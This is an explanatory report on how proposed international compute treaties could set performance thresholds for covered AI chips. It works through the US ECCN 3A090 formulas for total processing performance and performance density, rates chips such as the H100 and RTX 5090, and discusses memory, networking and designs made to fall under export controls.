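# Performance thresholds for deciding which chips a compute treaty must cover

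## What a coverage threshold has to do

A compute treaty is an agreement between states to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the computing hardware it needs. Such treaties exist only as proposals so far, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) placed the international ones at the conceptual or early negotiation stage as of April 2026. One of the fullest drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers regard superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Under the draft's articles, the United States and China would lead a coalition, prohibit the largest training runs and monitor the chips capable of them. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposed an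 agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Member states would agree on limits to computation, and hardware would report its own usage to the agency.

A compute treaty needs a coverage threshold, the performance level at or above which its duties (declaration, tracking, inspection) apply to a chip or a group of chips. Owners have none of these duties for hardware below the threshold.

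### Why the proposals control hardware

During training, a model learns from large collections of text, images or other data. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) describes training as often the most compute-intensive part of building a model. Developers of the most capable models need thousands of specialized, expensive chips at once, so a treaty has something physical to regulate.

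Ansari names three properties that make computing power governable. It is detectable, since a training run needs a site that draws a lot of electricity. It is excludable, since governments can deny access to advanced chips through export controls and licenses. And it is quantifiable, since its arithmetic operations can be counted. An algorithm or a finished model, by contrast, fits on a storage drive and can be copied without removing the original.

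The chips also come from very few places. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory they use, and that the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of plants could therefore count new chips as they leave. Chips already in use are harder to count, but Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI that trace 15.7 million of some 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

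Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use computation as a proxy. But the computation needed for a given level of capability falls as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use an estimate that it falls about threefold each year. On that estimate, a model that took 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 data-center chips to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024.

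Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that better algorithms also improve the largest models, so whoever has the most chips should stay ahead, and a treaty need only govern the frontier as it moves. This argument is useful for a treaty concerned with the most capable models at any given time. It is much less useful for MIRI's draft, which is meant to stop capabilities from advancing at all, so Scher and colleagues add restrictions on research into better algorithms.

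The coverage threshold matters when inspectors check compliance. In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, inspectors first locate the AI hardware, then rule out facilities that could not support a large training run, and then verify that the remaining facilities are not conducting one. The last step can work like an audit. A data center keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors confirm the entries, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. This accounting is only as reliable as the list of chips it covers, because no register records the hours of an uncovered chip.

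### The units of measurement

Computers train and run AI systems by performing arithmetic operations on floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for numbers with a fractional part. FLOP is the total number of these operations, and FLOP/s is the number a chip performs per second. A slow chip can reach any total if it runs for long enough.

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the matrix arithmetic of AI quickly. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once, or more specialized designs such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), use "accelerator" only for the whole circuit board that carries an AI chip and its memory, while Koopmanschap and Barten use it for the chip. Operators mount accelerators in servers, link servers into clusters and house clusters in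 data centers, so a treaty could in principle impose duties at any of these levels.

Numerical precision is the number of bits a chip uses to represent each number. Using fewer bits makes the numbers coarser but lets the chip process more of them per second. An H100 has a peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers, so a performance figure means little without its precision. Total processing performance (TPP), the main measure in US export controls, accounts for precision by multiplying a chip's rate by the bit length. For training totals, Scher and colleagues count the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the operations actually performed, so developers gain little by switching formats to lower the count.

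Utilization is the share of a chip's peak rate that a real training run achieves. It stays below 100 percent partly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent, which they call realistic but optimistic. They calculate that sixteen H100s using 8-bit arithmetic would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP at that utilization. The job would take about two weeks in 16-bit arithmetic at the same utilization.

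### Three different lines

Discussions of "compute thresholds" often conflate three kinds of limit. A training cap limits the total computation used to train one model. A group threshold applies to the combined capacity of a set of chips. A chip threshold applies to a single chip, regardless of how it is used. All three have some precedent in law, and all three appear in MIRI's draft. The draft states hardware capacity in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the 16-bit processing rate of a single H100, which corresponds to a TPP of 15,824.

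| Line | What it measures | Precedent | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Total FLOP in one training run | EU AI Act: extra duties for general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | Prohibition above 10^24 FLOP |
| Group threshold | Combined capacity of a set of chips | US Executive Order 14110: reporting for clusters above 10^20 operations per second and 100 Gbit/s of networking | Declaration and monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
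| Chip threshold | Performance of one chip | ECCN 3A090, the US export control entry for advanced AI chips | Reasonable efforts to monitor sales above 1 H100-equivalent |

The precedents are less strict than the treaty thresholds. The EU threshold triggers obligations without prohibiting anything. The American rule required reporting until an executive order revoked it in January 2025.

A chip threshold, a group threshold and a training cap can give different results for the same hardware. US export controls cover a single H100 in a university laboratory, but it falls far short of the group threshold in MIRI's draft. With the 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization above, it would take about 32 years to reach the training cap. A chip with half the H100's performance falls below a chip threshold of one H100-equivalent, yet forty of them in one building amount to 20 H100-equivalents and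 exceed the group threshold. Those forty would still have to run continuously for more than a year and a half to reach the cap.

The training cap expresses the treaty's purpose, and the hardware limits exist to make the cap enforceable. Scher and colleagues state that limiting the computing rate of unmonitored hardware makes a prohibited training run on it infeasibly slow. This link depends on assumptions about time, precision and utilization, so a drafter who copies a figure from one limit to another without them will get a meaningless result.

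### The two errors

Any definition of covered chips has to account for two possible errors. The threshold can leave out enough computing power for someone to carry out a prohibited training run on hardware the treaty does not cover. It can also be so broad that the treaty's requirements apply to people and machines that have no part in dangerous training.

Scher and colleagues argue that the risk from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, not merely on their share of the world's stock. A definition that covers 95 percent of computing power may still fail if the other five percent is enough for a forbidden run. Enforcement also can't easily close the gap, because the owner of an uncovered chip breaks no rule by keeping it.

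Scher and Thiergart note that monitoring more hardware costs more, may infringe on privacy once it extends to consumer devices, and may pose security risks at military data centers. Covering too much hardware can also weaken the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten find that undeclared facilities become much harder to detect as the amount of hardware of concern shrinks, so a very low threshold creates duties that nobody can reliably check.

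Scher and colleagues considered both errors when they set the threshold for groups of chips at 16 H100-equivalents. Hobbyists are unlikely to reach that threshold by accident, because 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Even that many chips would need two years to reach the training cap.

With a single number, a drafter can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other, because no wide gap in performance separates the chips that matter from the rest. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. Aarne and Petrie observe that NVIDIA's leading gaming GPUs are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its leading data-center GPUs. A performance threshold near that level will therefore either cover some gaming cards or miss some data-center chips of similar speed.

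Researchers disagree about whether to risk covering too many chips or too few. Scher and Thiergart expect the danger from AI to outweigh the costs of monitoring in most cases, which favors a low threshold. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer GPUs, even those above the threshold, if governments make some effort to limit the cards' usefulness in large systems and to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them. They reason that inspectors and intelligence agencies would soon notice large-scale use by a state or a major company, and that recalling the cards already in people's homes would be impractical.

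Much of this disagreement is about how well many scattered devices can train one model together. Aarne and Petrie think it unlikely that anyone will train very powerful models, by the standards of the time, across large numbers of home computers. Scher and Thiergart are less sure. They warn that effective pooling of gaming GPUs would pose major problems for verification, although they expect whistleblowers or intelligence services to detect a large-scale attempt. On either view, the safety of an exemption depends on monitoring buyers and sites rather than on the performance of individual cards.

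### An unsettled definition

Work on verifying AI agreements covers inspections, cameras and security features on chips in detail. It has mostly put off deciding which chips these measures should apply to, as the researchers acknowledge. Scher and Thiergart defer to the US export control criteria "for the sake of simplicity". Those criteria consider total performance, performance density (performance relative to the area of the chip's silicon) and whether the maker markets the chip for data centers. Scher and Thiergart leave a comprehensive analysis to future work because it depends on technical advances that are hard to foresee, and they note that the US government had already revised its first version of the criteria.

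Aarne and Petrie list the definition of an AI-relevant chip among the parameters that an international body would have to negotiate, along with any exception for consumer GPUs and the meaning of "data center". They argue that the right answer depends on the treaty's goals, the state of technology and the assessment of risk at the time, but they are optimistic that negotiators can find one. They cite the October 2023 revision of ECCN 3A090, which seems to have covered the relevant chips, since smuggling then replaced legal workarounds.

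That is fair evidence that officials can write a workable definition, but an export rule has a narrower purpose than a treaty. It only has to cover the chips worth denying to certain foreign buyers at the point of sale, while a treaty has to cover every chip that could contribute materially to a prohibited run, including those already installed in its members' own data centers. Aarne and Petrie offer the American thresholds only as a starting point.

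MIRI's draft relies on the combined capacity of a group of chips to make the exact boundary of "AI chip" matter less. The boundary still matters in the articles on production and sale, because somebody has to decide whether to track a chip when it leaves the factory, before it belongs to any cluster. Scher and colleagues leave the precise definition to an annex they have not written.

Koopmanschap and Barten instead confine their analysis to AI accelerators. They exclude consumer GPUs and central processing units (the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers), and take no position on how high the threshold should be. Four of the eight proposals they compare specify compute thresholds, all of them for amounts of training or for processing speed, and their comparison lists no separate limit for a single chip. They conclude that monitoring declared facilities stays workable even as the threshold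 falls, but this holds partly because they exclude older and general-purpose chips, which lack built-in security. A treaty that also had to cover those chips could not assume the same.

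## How total processing performance and performance density are calculated

A treaty's definition of covered chips may well begin with the wording of Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090, since researchers already borrow the US export control criteria. ECCN 3A090 is an entry on the Commerce Control List, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) list of goods that may need a US export license. BIS is part of the Commerce Department. Classifying a chip under this entry requires two numbers, its total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density.

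The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first version of entry 3A090 in October 2022 and the present thresholds a year later. In the later rule, BIS (2023) responded to 43 public comments, including a complaint that only a small group of experts could fully understand the original. BIS disagreed but rewrote the entry to simplify the calculations. In February 2025, it reprinted the entry with the same formulas and thresholds in a correction to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025).

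### From a datasheet to a TPP rating

The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all the processing units on the chip

Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication. Each number in the resulting matrix is a sum of many products, so the hardware repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. This step is called a multiply-accumulate and appears in the regulation as D = A × B + C. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second.

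The 2 is there because each step contains a multiplication and an addition, which chip makers by convention count as two operations. A chip capable of 150 trillion multiply-accumulates a second therefore has 300 TFLOP/s on its datasheet, or 300 TOPS (trillions of operations per second) if it works on whole numbers. Since 2 × MacTOPS is already the datasheet figure, the formula reduces to a shortcut:

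TPP = datasheet rate in TFLOP/s (or TOPS) × number of bits

The H100's 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, for example, corresponds to 494.5 MacTOPS, and both routes give a TPP of 15,824.

TPP uses the bit length of the wider of the two numbers the chip multiplies, A or B. Many AI accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits to limit rounding errors. The wider total does not raise the TPP.

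Multiplying by the bit length puts ratings at different precisions on one scale. On many chips, halving the width of the numbers doubles the rate, because the same circuits and data paths can handle twice as many numbers at once, so the product stays the same. BIS gives the example of a chip that reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 TOPS at 8 bits or 300 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. Without the bit length, the 8-bit figure would make the chip look twice as powerful. ECCN 3A991.p, a neighboring entry for less sensitive chips that starts at 8 TOPS, omits the bit length, so a chip's figure under it depends on the precision used. The product is not constant on every chip, however, and a maker can build one whose 4-bit rate is far more than double its 8-bit rate.

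Under the entry, if a chip supports several precisions with different TPP values, the highest one counts. The calculation must use the chip's rate for dense matrices, where it processes every number. It must not use the doubled rate that makers often advertise for chips with structured sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a fixed pattern.

NVIDIA advertises its GeForce RTX 5090 gaming card at 3,352 "AI TOPS", a 4-bit rate with sparsity. Halving that gives a dense rate of 1,676 TOPS, and multiplying by 4 bits gives a TPP of 6,704. One of the card's 16-bit modes has a TPP only half as high, so the card would fall below 4,800 if NVIDIA could choose the mode.

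The last step is to add up the TPP of the chip's processing units. If a chip combines a graphics processor with a separate neural processor, its TPP is the sum of the two. The entry does not define "processing unit", so people could disagree about which circuits count. The usual figure of 15,824 for the H100 counts only the units built for matrix arithmetic, although other circuits on the chip can also multiply and add.

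TPP uses a chip's theoretical peak performance, so it does not measure the utilization a real training run achieves. The peak is useful for a treaty because engineers can calculate it from the number of arithmetic units and the clock speed, without states first having to agree on a test program.

### Which silicon counts

Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a finished chip may contain several. The applicable area includes the full area of every logic die made with non-planar transistors. In these transistors, the channel that carries current rises from the surface, usually as a thin fin, instead of lying flat as in older planar designs. Manufacturers adopted them at about the generation they call 16 or 14 nanometres, and today's AI accelerators all use them.

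The whole die counts, including the caches and connections, which do no arithmetic. Memory dies do not count because they are not logic dies, so the stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside an H100 do not change its density. Logic dies made with planar transistors do not count either. If a chip has only planar dies, its applicable area is zero and its density is undefined. On a literal reading, only the threshold that depends on TPP alone can cover it.

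When a package contains several dies, its performance density is their total TPP divided by their total applicable area. A die with a TPP of 2,500 and an applicable area of 700 square millimetres has a performance density of about 3.6. A package with two of these dies has a TPP of 5,000 and an applicable area of 1,400 square millimetres, which gives the same density. Combining dies can therefore take a product past a TPP threshold, but its performance density doesn't change if the dies are identical.

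This complicates counting chips as they leave the factory. A die may go to a different company for packaging, and the finished chip's rating depends on what else that company puts in the package. Inspectors who visited only the plants that make the dies could not always tell which finished chips the treaty would cover.

### The four branches

ECCN 3A090 has two paragraphs for processing chips, each with two alternative tests. A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The processing-chip tests apply to any chip with a digital processing unit. BIS lists GPUs, TPUs, reprogrammable chips and chips built for one application as examples, so renaming a product does not take it outside the definition.

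| Branch | TPP | Performance density | Chips it is aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any | The most powerful chips, whatever their size |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Smaller chips that use their silicon efficiently |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Mid-range chips |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Smaller and moderately efficient chips |

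Branch a.1 keeps the performance threshold of the 2022 rule. That rule also had a test for how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed it in 2023 after makers redesigned chips to stay under the test's threshold. BIS later explained that it had learned of uncontrolled chips that were nearly as capable of training AI models as controlled ones.

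The density test in branch a.2 is meant to stop a buyer from ordering a larger number of smaller data-center chips with the same combined power as the restricted ones, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). For example, NVIDIA's L4, a small data-center chip, has a TPP of 1,936, well below 4,800. Three L4s together have a TPP of 5,808, more than NVIDIA's much larger A100, and contain only about 7 percent more silicon. A buyer who switched from A100s to L4s would need extra boards and connections, but would lose hardly any silicon efficiency.

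BIS could have covered the L4 by lowering the TPP threshold to 1,600 for every chip. This would also have covered NVIDIA's V100, from 2017, which has a TPP of 2,000. Three V100s, like three L4s, have a higher combined TPP than one A100, but they contain almost three times as much silicon as the three L4s. The silicon area needed for a given amount of computation is a rough guide to its manufacturing and electricity costs, so the density test identifies the chips worth buying in bulk.

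A chip with a TPP of 4,800 has a performance density of 5.92 if its area is about 811 square millimetres, which is close to the largest die that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Branch a.2 therefore covers, roughly, any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 whose design would reach 4,800 if enlarged to that size. At the minimum TPP of 1,600, the branch covers chips of up to 270 square millimetres.

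Paragraph b covers chips that fall somewhat below the thresholds in paragraph a. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "gray zone" of chips that require notification before export and may face restrictions later. Under the 2023 rule, exporters could use the Notified Advanced Computing license exception for data-center chips in paragraph b but not for those in paragraph a. A treaty could adopt the same two levels, requiring inspection of the stronger chips and declaration of the weaker ones.

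In branch b.1, the minimum density of 1.6 has little effect on ordinary chips. A TPP of 2,400 at that density implies an area of 1,500 square millimetres, nearly twice the maximum for a normally manufactured die. Any single-die chip in the branch's TPP range that uses non-planar transistors is therefore dense enough, and only packages with a lot of silicon can fall below the minimum. Branch b.2 extends paragraph b down to a TPP of 1,600, where it covers chips of up to 500 square millimetres. It has no upper limit on TPP, so a chip with a TPP of 5,000 and a density of 4 fits both b.2 and a.1. A treaty with different duties for each paragraph would have to state which one prevails.

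Chips with a TPP below 1,600 are outside all four branches, whatever their performance density. Chips with a TPP from 1,600 to below 2,400 are also outside them if their performance density is under 3.2. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if they are neither designed nor marketed for data centers.

The branches apply to one chip at a time. A related entry, ECCN 4A090, extends the controls to a server or circuit board if any chip in it meets the limits of paragraph a. The entry does not add up the chips' TPP, so a server whose chips each have a TPP of 1,500 is outside it, however many chips it holds.

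### Eight chips rated

The table below applies the formulas to chipmakers' published peak rates and die areas. The die area for NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell-generation chip with two large dies, is an estimate.

| Chip | Peak dense rate | TPP | Logic area (mm²) | Performance density | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA T4 | 65 TFLOP/s at 16 bits | 1,040 | 545 | 1.9 | No |
| NVIDIA V100 | 125 TFLOP/s at 16 bits | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | No |
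| NVIDIA L4 | 121 TFLOP/s at 16 bits | 1,936 | 294 | 6.6 | Yes, a.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 256 TFLOP/s at 16 bits | 4,096 | 456 to 624 | 6.6 to 9.0 | Yes, a.2 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 312 TFLOP/s at 16 bits | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Yes, a.1 |
| NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 | 1,676 TFLOP/s at 4 bits | 6,704 | 750 | 8.9 | Yes, a.1 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes, a.1 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2,250 TFLOP/s at 16 bits | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22.5 | Yes, a.1 |

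NVIDIA rates the T4 at 65 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 130 TOPS with 8-bit numbers and 260 TOPS with 4-bit numbers. Multiplying each rate by its bit length gives the same TPP of 1,040. The V100 is faster but is also not covered, because its TPP is below the b.1 minimum and its performance density is below the b.2 minimum.

The A100 exceeds the a.1 threshold by only 4 percent. A version with a TPP of 4,700 on the same die would have a density of 5.7 and move to paragraph b. An H100 would have to lose more than two thirds of its rated performance to get below a TPP of 4,800. Its density would then be just under 5.92, so it would also move to paragraph b.

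The original Ascend 910, which Huawei launched in 2019, shows how the area rule works for a package with different kinds of silicon. It contains a compute die of 456 square millimetres, an input/output die of 168 square millimetres, stacks of memory and two blank pieces of silicon. The memory and the blanks do not count towards the applicable area. Whether the input/output die counts depends on its transistors, but the density stays above 5.92 either way, because the two dies total 624 square millimetres and the area would have to exceed 692 to bring the density below that level.

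The RTX 5090 is a gaming card, but it is covered because its TPP exceeds 4,800, the limit for exempting chips not meant for data centers. Its TPP is also higher than the A100's, which fits Aarne and Petrie's observation about gaming GPUs.

Dividing a chip's TPP by 15,824 converts it to H100-equivalents. The thresholds of 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600 are about 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10 H100-equivalents. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require sales of chips above one H100-equivalent to be monitored, which is more than three times the threshold in a.1. The L4, Ascend 910, A100 and RTX 5090 meet the American criteria but fall below the draft's threshold for sales.

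### Who establishes the number

The processing rate used in the calculation usually comes from the chip's manufacturer. The control entry uses the theoretical maximum rate, which it defines as the highest value the manufacturer claims for the chip in a manual or brochure. A company that sells chips openly has little reason to understate their speed, since customers pay for performance. But it has an incentive to do so when a lower rating would exempt the chip from controls, and customers who order a chip of their own design may never publish a datasheet.

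The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this problem in January 2025, in the original version of the due diligence rule. Most companies that design AI chips hire a manufacturer, called a foundry, to make them. BIS found that designers could misrepresent a chip's performance and the foundry would struggle to detect it. Contracts could bar the foundry from analyzing the design file, and even a foundry that can analyze the file may find performance hard to assess. A customer could also order a die that looks harmless and have another company package it into a product above the thresholds.

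In 2023, BIS told foundries to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the 3A090 thresholds. The January 2025 rule therefore reversed the burden of proof by requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or with non-planar transistors, falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers.

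A trusted designer can overcome the presumption by attesting to the chip's TPP and performance density, but a buyer cannot. BIS keeps a list of approved designers. The rule also accepted "authorized" designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain other countries, mostly US allies, if they agreed to supply information that the foundry would report to BIS. From April 2026, these designers also had to apply for approval.

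The alternative is to count transistors. The foundry or approved company that packages the chip can attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors on its advanced logic dies. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The firm can estimate the count by multiplying the die's area by the most transistors the manufacturing process can fit on each square millimetre. This gives an upper bound, which may be far above the true number, so a result below the limit is conclusive. In borderline cases, the firm can run standard software on the design file.

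BIS preferred these measures because a foundry knows which process it used and can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company. They don't measure performance directly, however, and some chips with many transistors do little AI arithmetic. A treaty could use them in the same way, as a simple first test that clears most chips so that only the rest need closer examination.

Independent testing came a year later, and only for a narrow class of exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to export certain chips to China and Macau. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory bandwidth, as NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X do. Before each shipment leaves the United States, a laboratory must confirm the specifications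 in the license application.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the exporter, the recipient or any other party to the sale. It can test a representative sample from each batch, rather than every chip, to confirm that the TPP, two measures of data transfer and the memory capacity do not exceed the declared values. The exporter must also report the chip's peak power consumption and explain any changes to the specifications since the model's launch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time.

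This test is the closest existing model for inspecting declared ratings, but it leaves much of a treaty's problem unsolved. It applies only to chips whose makers already admit they are covered, so nobody has to test whether a chip declared at a TPP of 1,500 is really above 1,600. The laboratory also does not confirm performance density, so the test could not settle a dispute about branch a.2 or paragraph b.

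The rule prescribes no test procedure, and proving an upper limit is difficult. Running a program shows that a chip can reach a certain speed, but not that it has no faster mode or that its disabled circuits can't be switched on later. A laboratory would also have to examine the chip's design, count its arithmetic units and establish its maximum clock speed. Rival states would probably object to an American laboratory as the sole judge, so a treaty would need a testing body that all parties accept.

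### The text in force in December 2026

BIS changed the rules around ECCN 3A090 again with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, along with its worldwide license requirement for advanced chips and two license exceptions that the February 2025 version of 3A090 still listed. It also tightened controls on foundries and packaging companies when an advanced chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized.

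In Holland & Knight's summary, the main changes concern destinations, data centers, chip designers and license exceptions rather than the performance thresholds. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the new rule still identifies covered chips through 3A090. The rule also uses TPP in a new way, requiring a license for chips going to any data center that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or certain other countries.

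The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. Dividing 12 million by 15,824 gives 758, which matches the familiar formula. This is good but indirect evidence that BIS has not changed the definition of TPP or the four branches since 2023. A treaty drafter who wants the exact wording should take it from the November 2026 rule, because the license requirements and exceptions printed with the entry in February 2025 are out of date.

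## What the two measures miss, and how chip designs have responded

TPP and performance density leave out a chip's memory, its links to other chips and the software available for it, and they are based on a peak rate that real programs do not reach. Some of these omissions matter little for training but a great deal for inference (running a finished model). Chip makers have also exploited these omissions by designing chips that fall just outside US export controls but remain useful for AI.

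### Memory

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units. During training, a chip works on long stretches of text at once and can use each number it fetches for many calculations. Inference in a language model has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The Google researchers Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that prefill resembles training and is often limited by computing speed, while decode is limited by memory.

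Engineers describe this with the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models:

achievable rate = the smaller of P and B × I

P is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it reads. NVIDIA's H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so a program must perform about 295 operations per byte (P/B) to reach the chip's peak rate. The large matrix multiplications in training can reach that level. Decode performs only about two operations per byte of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026).

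A chip with a modest TPP and fast memory can therefore serve models well. NVIDIA's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has 15 percent of the H100's TPP but reads 4.0 trillion bytes a second from memory. If each chip serves one user with a model of 70 billion weights, stored at one byte per weight, it has to read all 70 gigabytes (GB) for every token. This takes the H100 about 21 milliseconds, which allows at most 48 tokens a second. The H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds, which allows up to 57. The arithmetic takes the H20 less than half a millisecond, so its lower TPP makes almost no difference.

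The H100 regains its advantage when a chip serves many users at once, because each weight it reads can contribute to several answers. In this example, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295. But the chip also keeps a cache for each user's conversation, which it must reread for every token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* finds that with long conversations or documents, this cache can be about as large as the weights, or larger. Users cannot normally share it, so memory bandwidth remains important even on a busy server.

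The cache and the weights also have to fit in memory. The 70 GB model would leave 10 GB free on an 80 GB H100 and 26 GB on a 96 GB H20. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of decode speed, treats memory capacity as a hard limit and stops adding simultaneous requests once a chip's memory is full. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* points out that the model determines how much capacity the buyer needs. Consumer devices don't have enough memory to hold a frontier model.

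DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights. At one byte per weight, storing them takes nine 80 GB chips or five of NVIDIA's 141 GB H200s. DeepSeek uses many more. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes units of 32 chips for the prefill phase alone.

Training needs several times more memory per weight than inference, because the training program also stores data on how it is adjusting each weight. Developers can spread this data over more chips, but this increases traffic between them. TPP does not reflect memory capacity or traffic between chips. NVIDIA's RTX 5090 gaming card has a higher TPP than its A100 data-center chip but only 32 GB of memory, compared with up to 80 GB on the A100.

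For a treaty that only caps training, fast memory is the less serious omission. The exception is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the results, so decode can make up much of the run. A chip like the H20 would contribute more to such a run than its TPP suggests.

### Networking, software and achieved speed

During a large training run, the chips repeatedly combine their results. If the links between them are slow, the chips spend more time waiting, although engineers can reduce the wait by sending data while the chips are still calculating. Large models also need several chips for inference. Ma and Patterson note that these chips exchange many small messages, so the delay on each message matters more than the link's bandwidth. A treaty that measured only interconnect bandwidth would miss this delay.

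Two chips with the same TPP can do different amounts of useful work, in both training and inference, because their software differs. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that AMD's best chip of 2025 had a 16-bit peak rate 12 percent above NVIDIA's best. They still expect NVIDIA to stay dominant, in large part because its CUDA software is more efficient and more widely supported than AMD's or Intel's. But it would be unwise for a treaty to rate a chip lower for poor software, because the owner can install better software after the inspectors leave.

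TPP also assumes ideal conditions. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, a chip could reach its theoretical peak only if cooling were adequate, the data were already beside the arithmetic units, memory never caused a delay, and no operation depended on another. Real programs fall short of that peak by amounts that vary with the chip and the task.

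This gap is likely to grow for work that depends on memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the 16-bit computing speed of NVIDIA's data-center chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. A decade at those rates would multiply computing speed by about 127 and bandwidth by about eight. A TPP threshold set today would then apply to chips with much less bandwidth relative to their computing speed.

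### The A800 and H800

Under the first version of the rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a license for China only if it both reached 4,800 on the measure BIS later renamed TPP and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with other chips. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) shows that the 600 GB/s excluded traffic to and from ordinary working memory.

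The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a maker could escape it by designing a chip that failed either one. NVIDIA made versions of its A100 and H100, called the A800 and H800, with slower links but unchanged AI arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe them as basically identical to the originals apart from the links and, on the H800, slower 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI training.

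The table below gives NVIDIA's specifications before and after the changes, with TPP and performance density calculated from them. The A100 row is for the 80 GB version. One TB/s is a trillion bytes a second.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link to other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s |
| A800 (2022 rule) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
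| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H800 (2022 rule) | 15,824 | 19.4 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H20 (2023 rule) | 2,368 | 2.9 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 24 GB | 1.0 TB/s | None dedicated |
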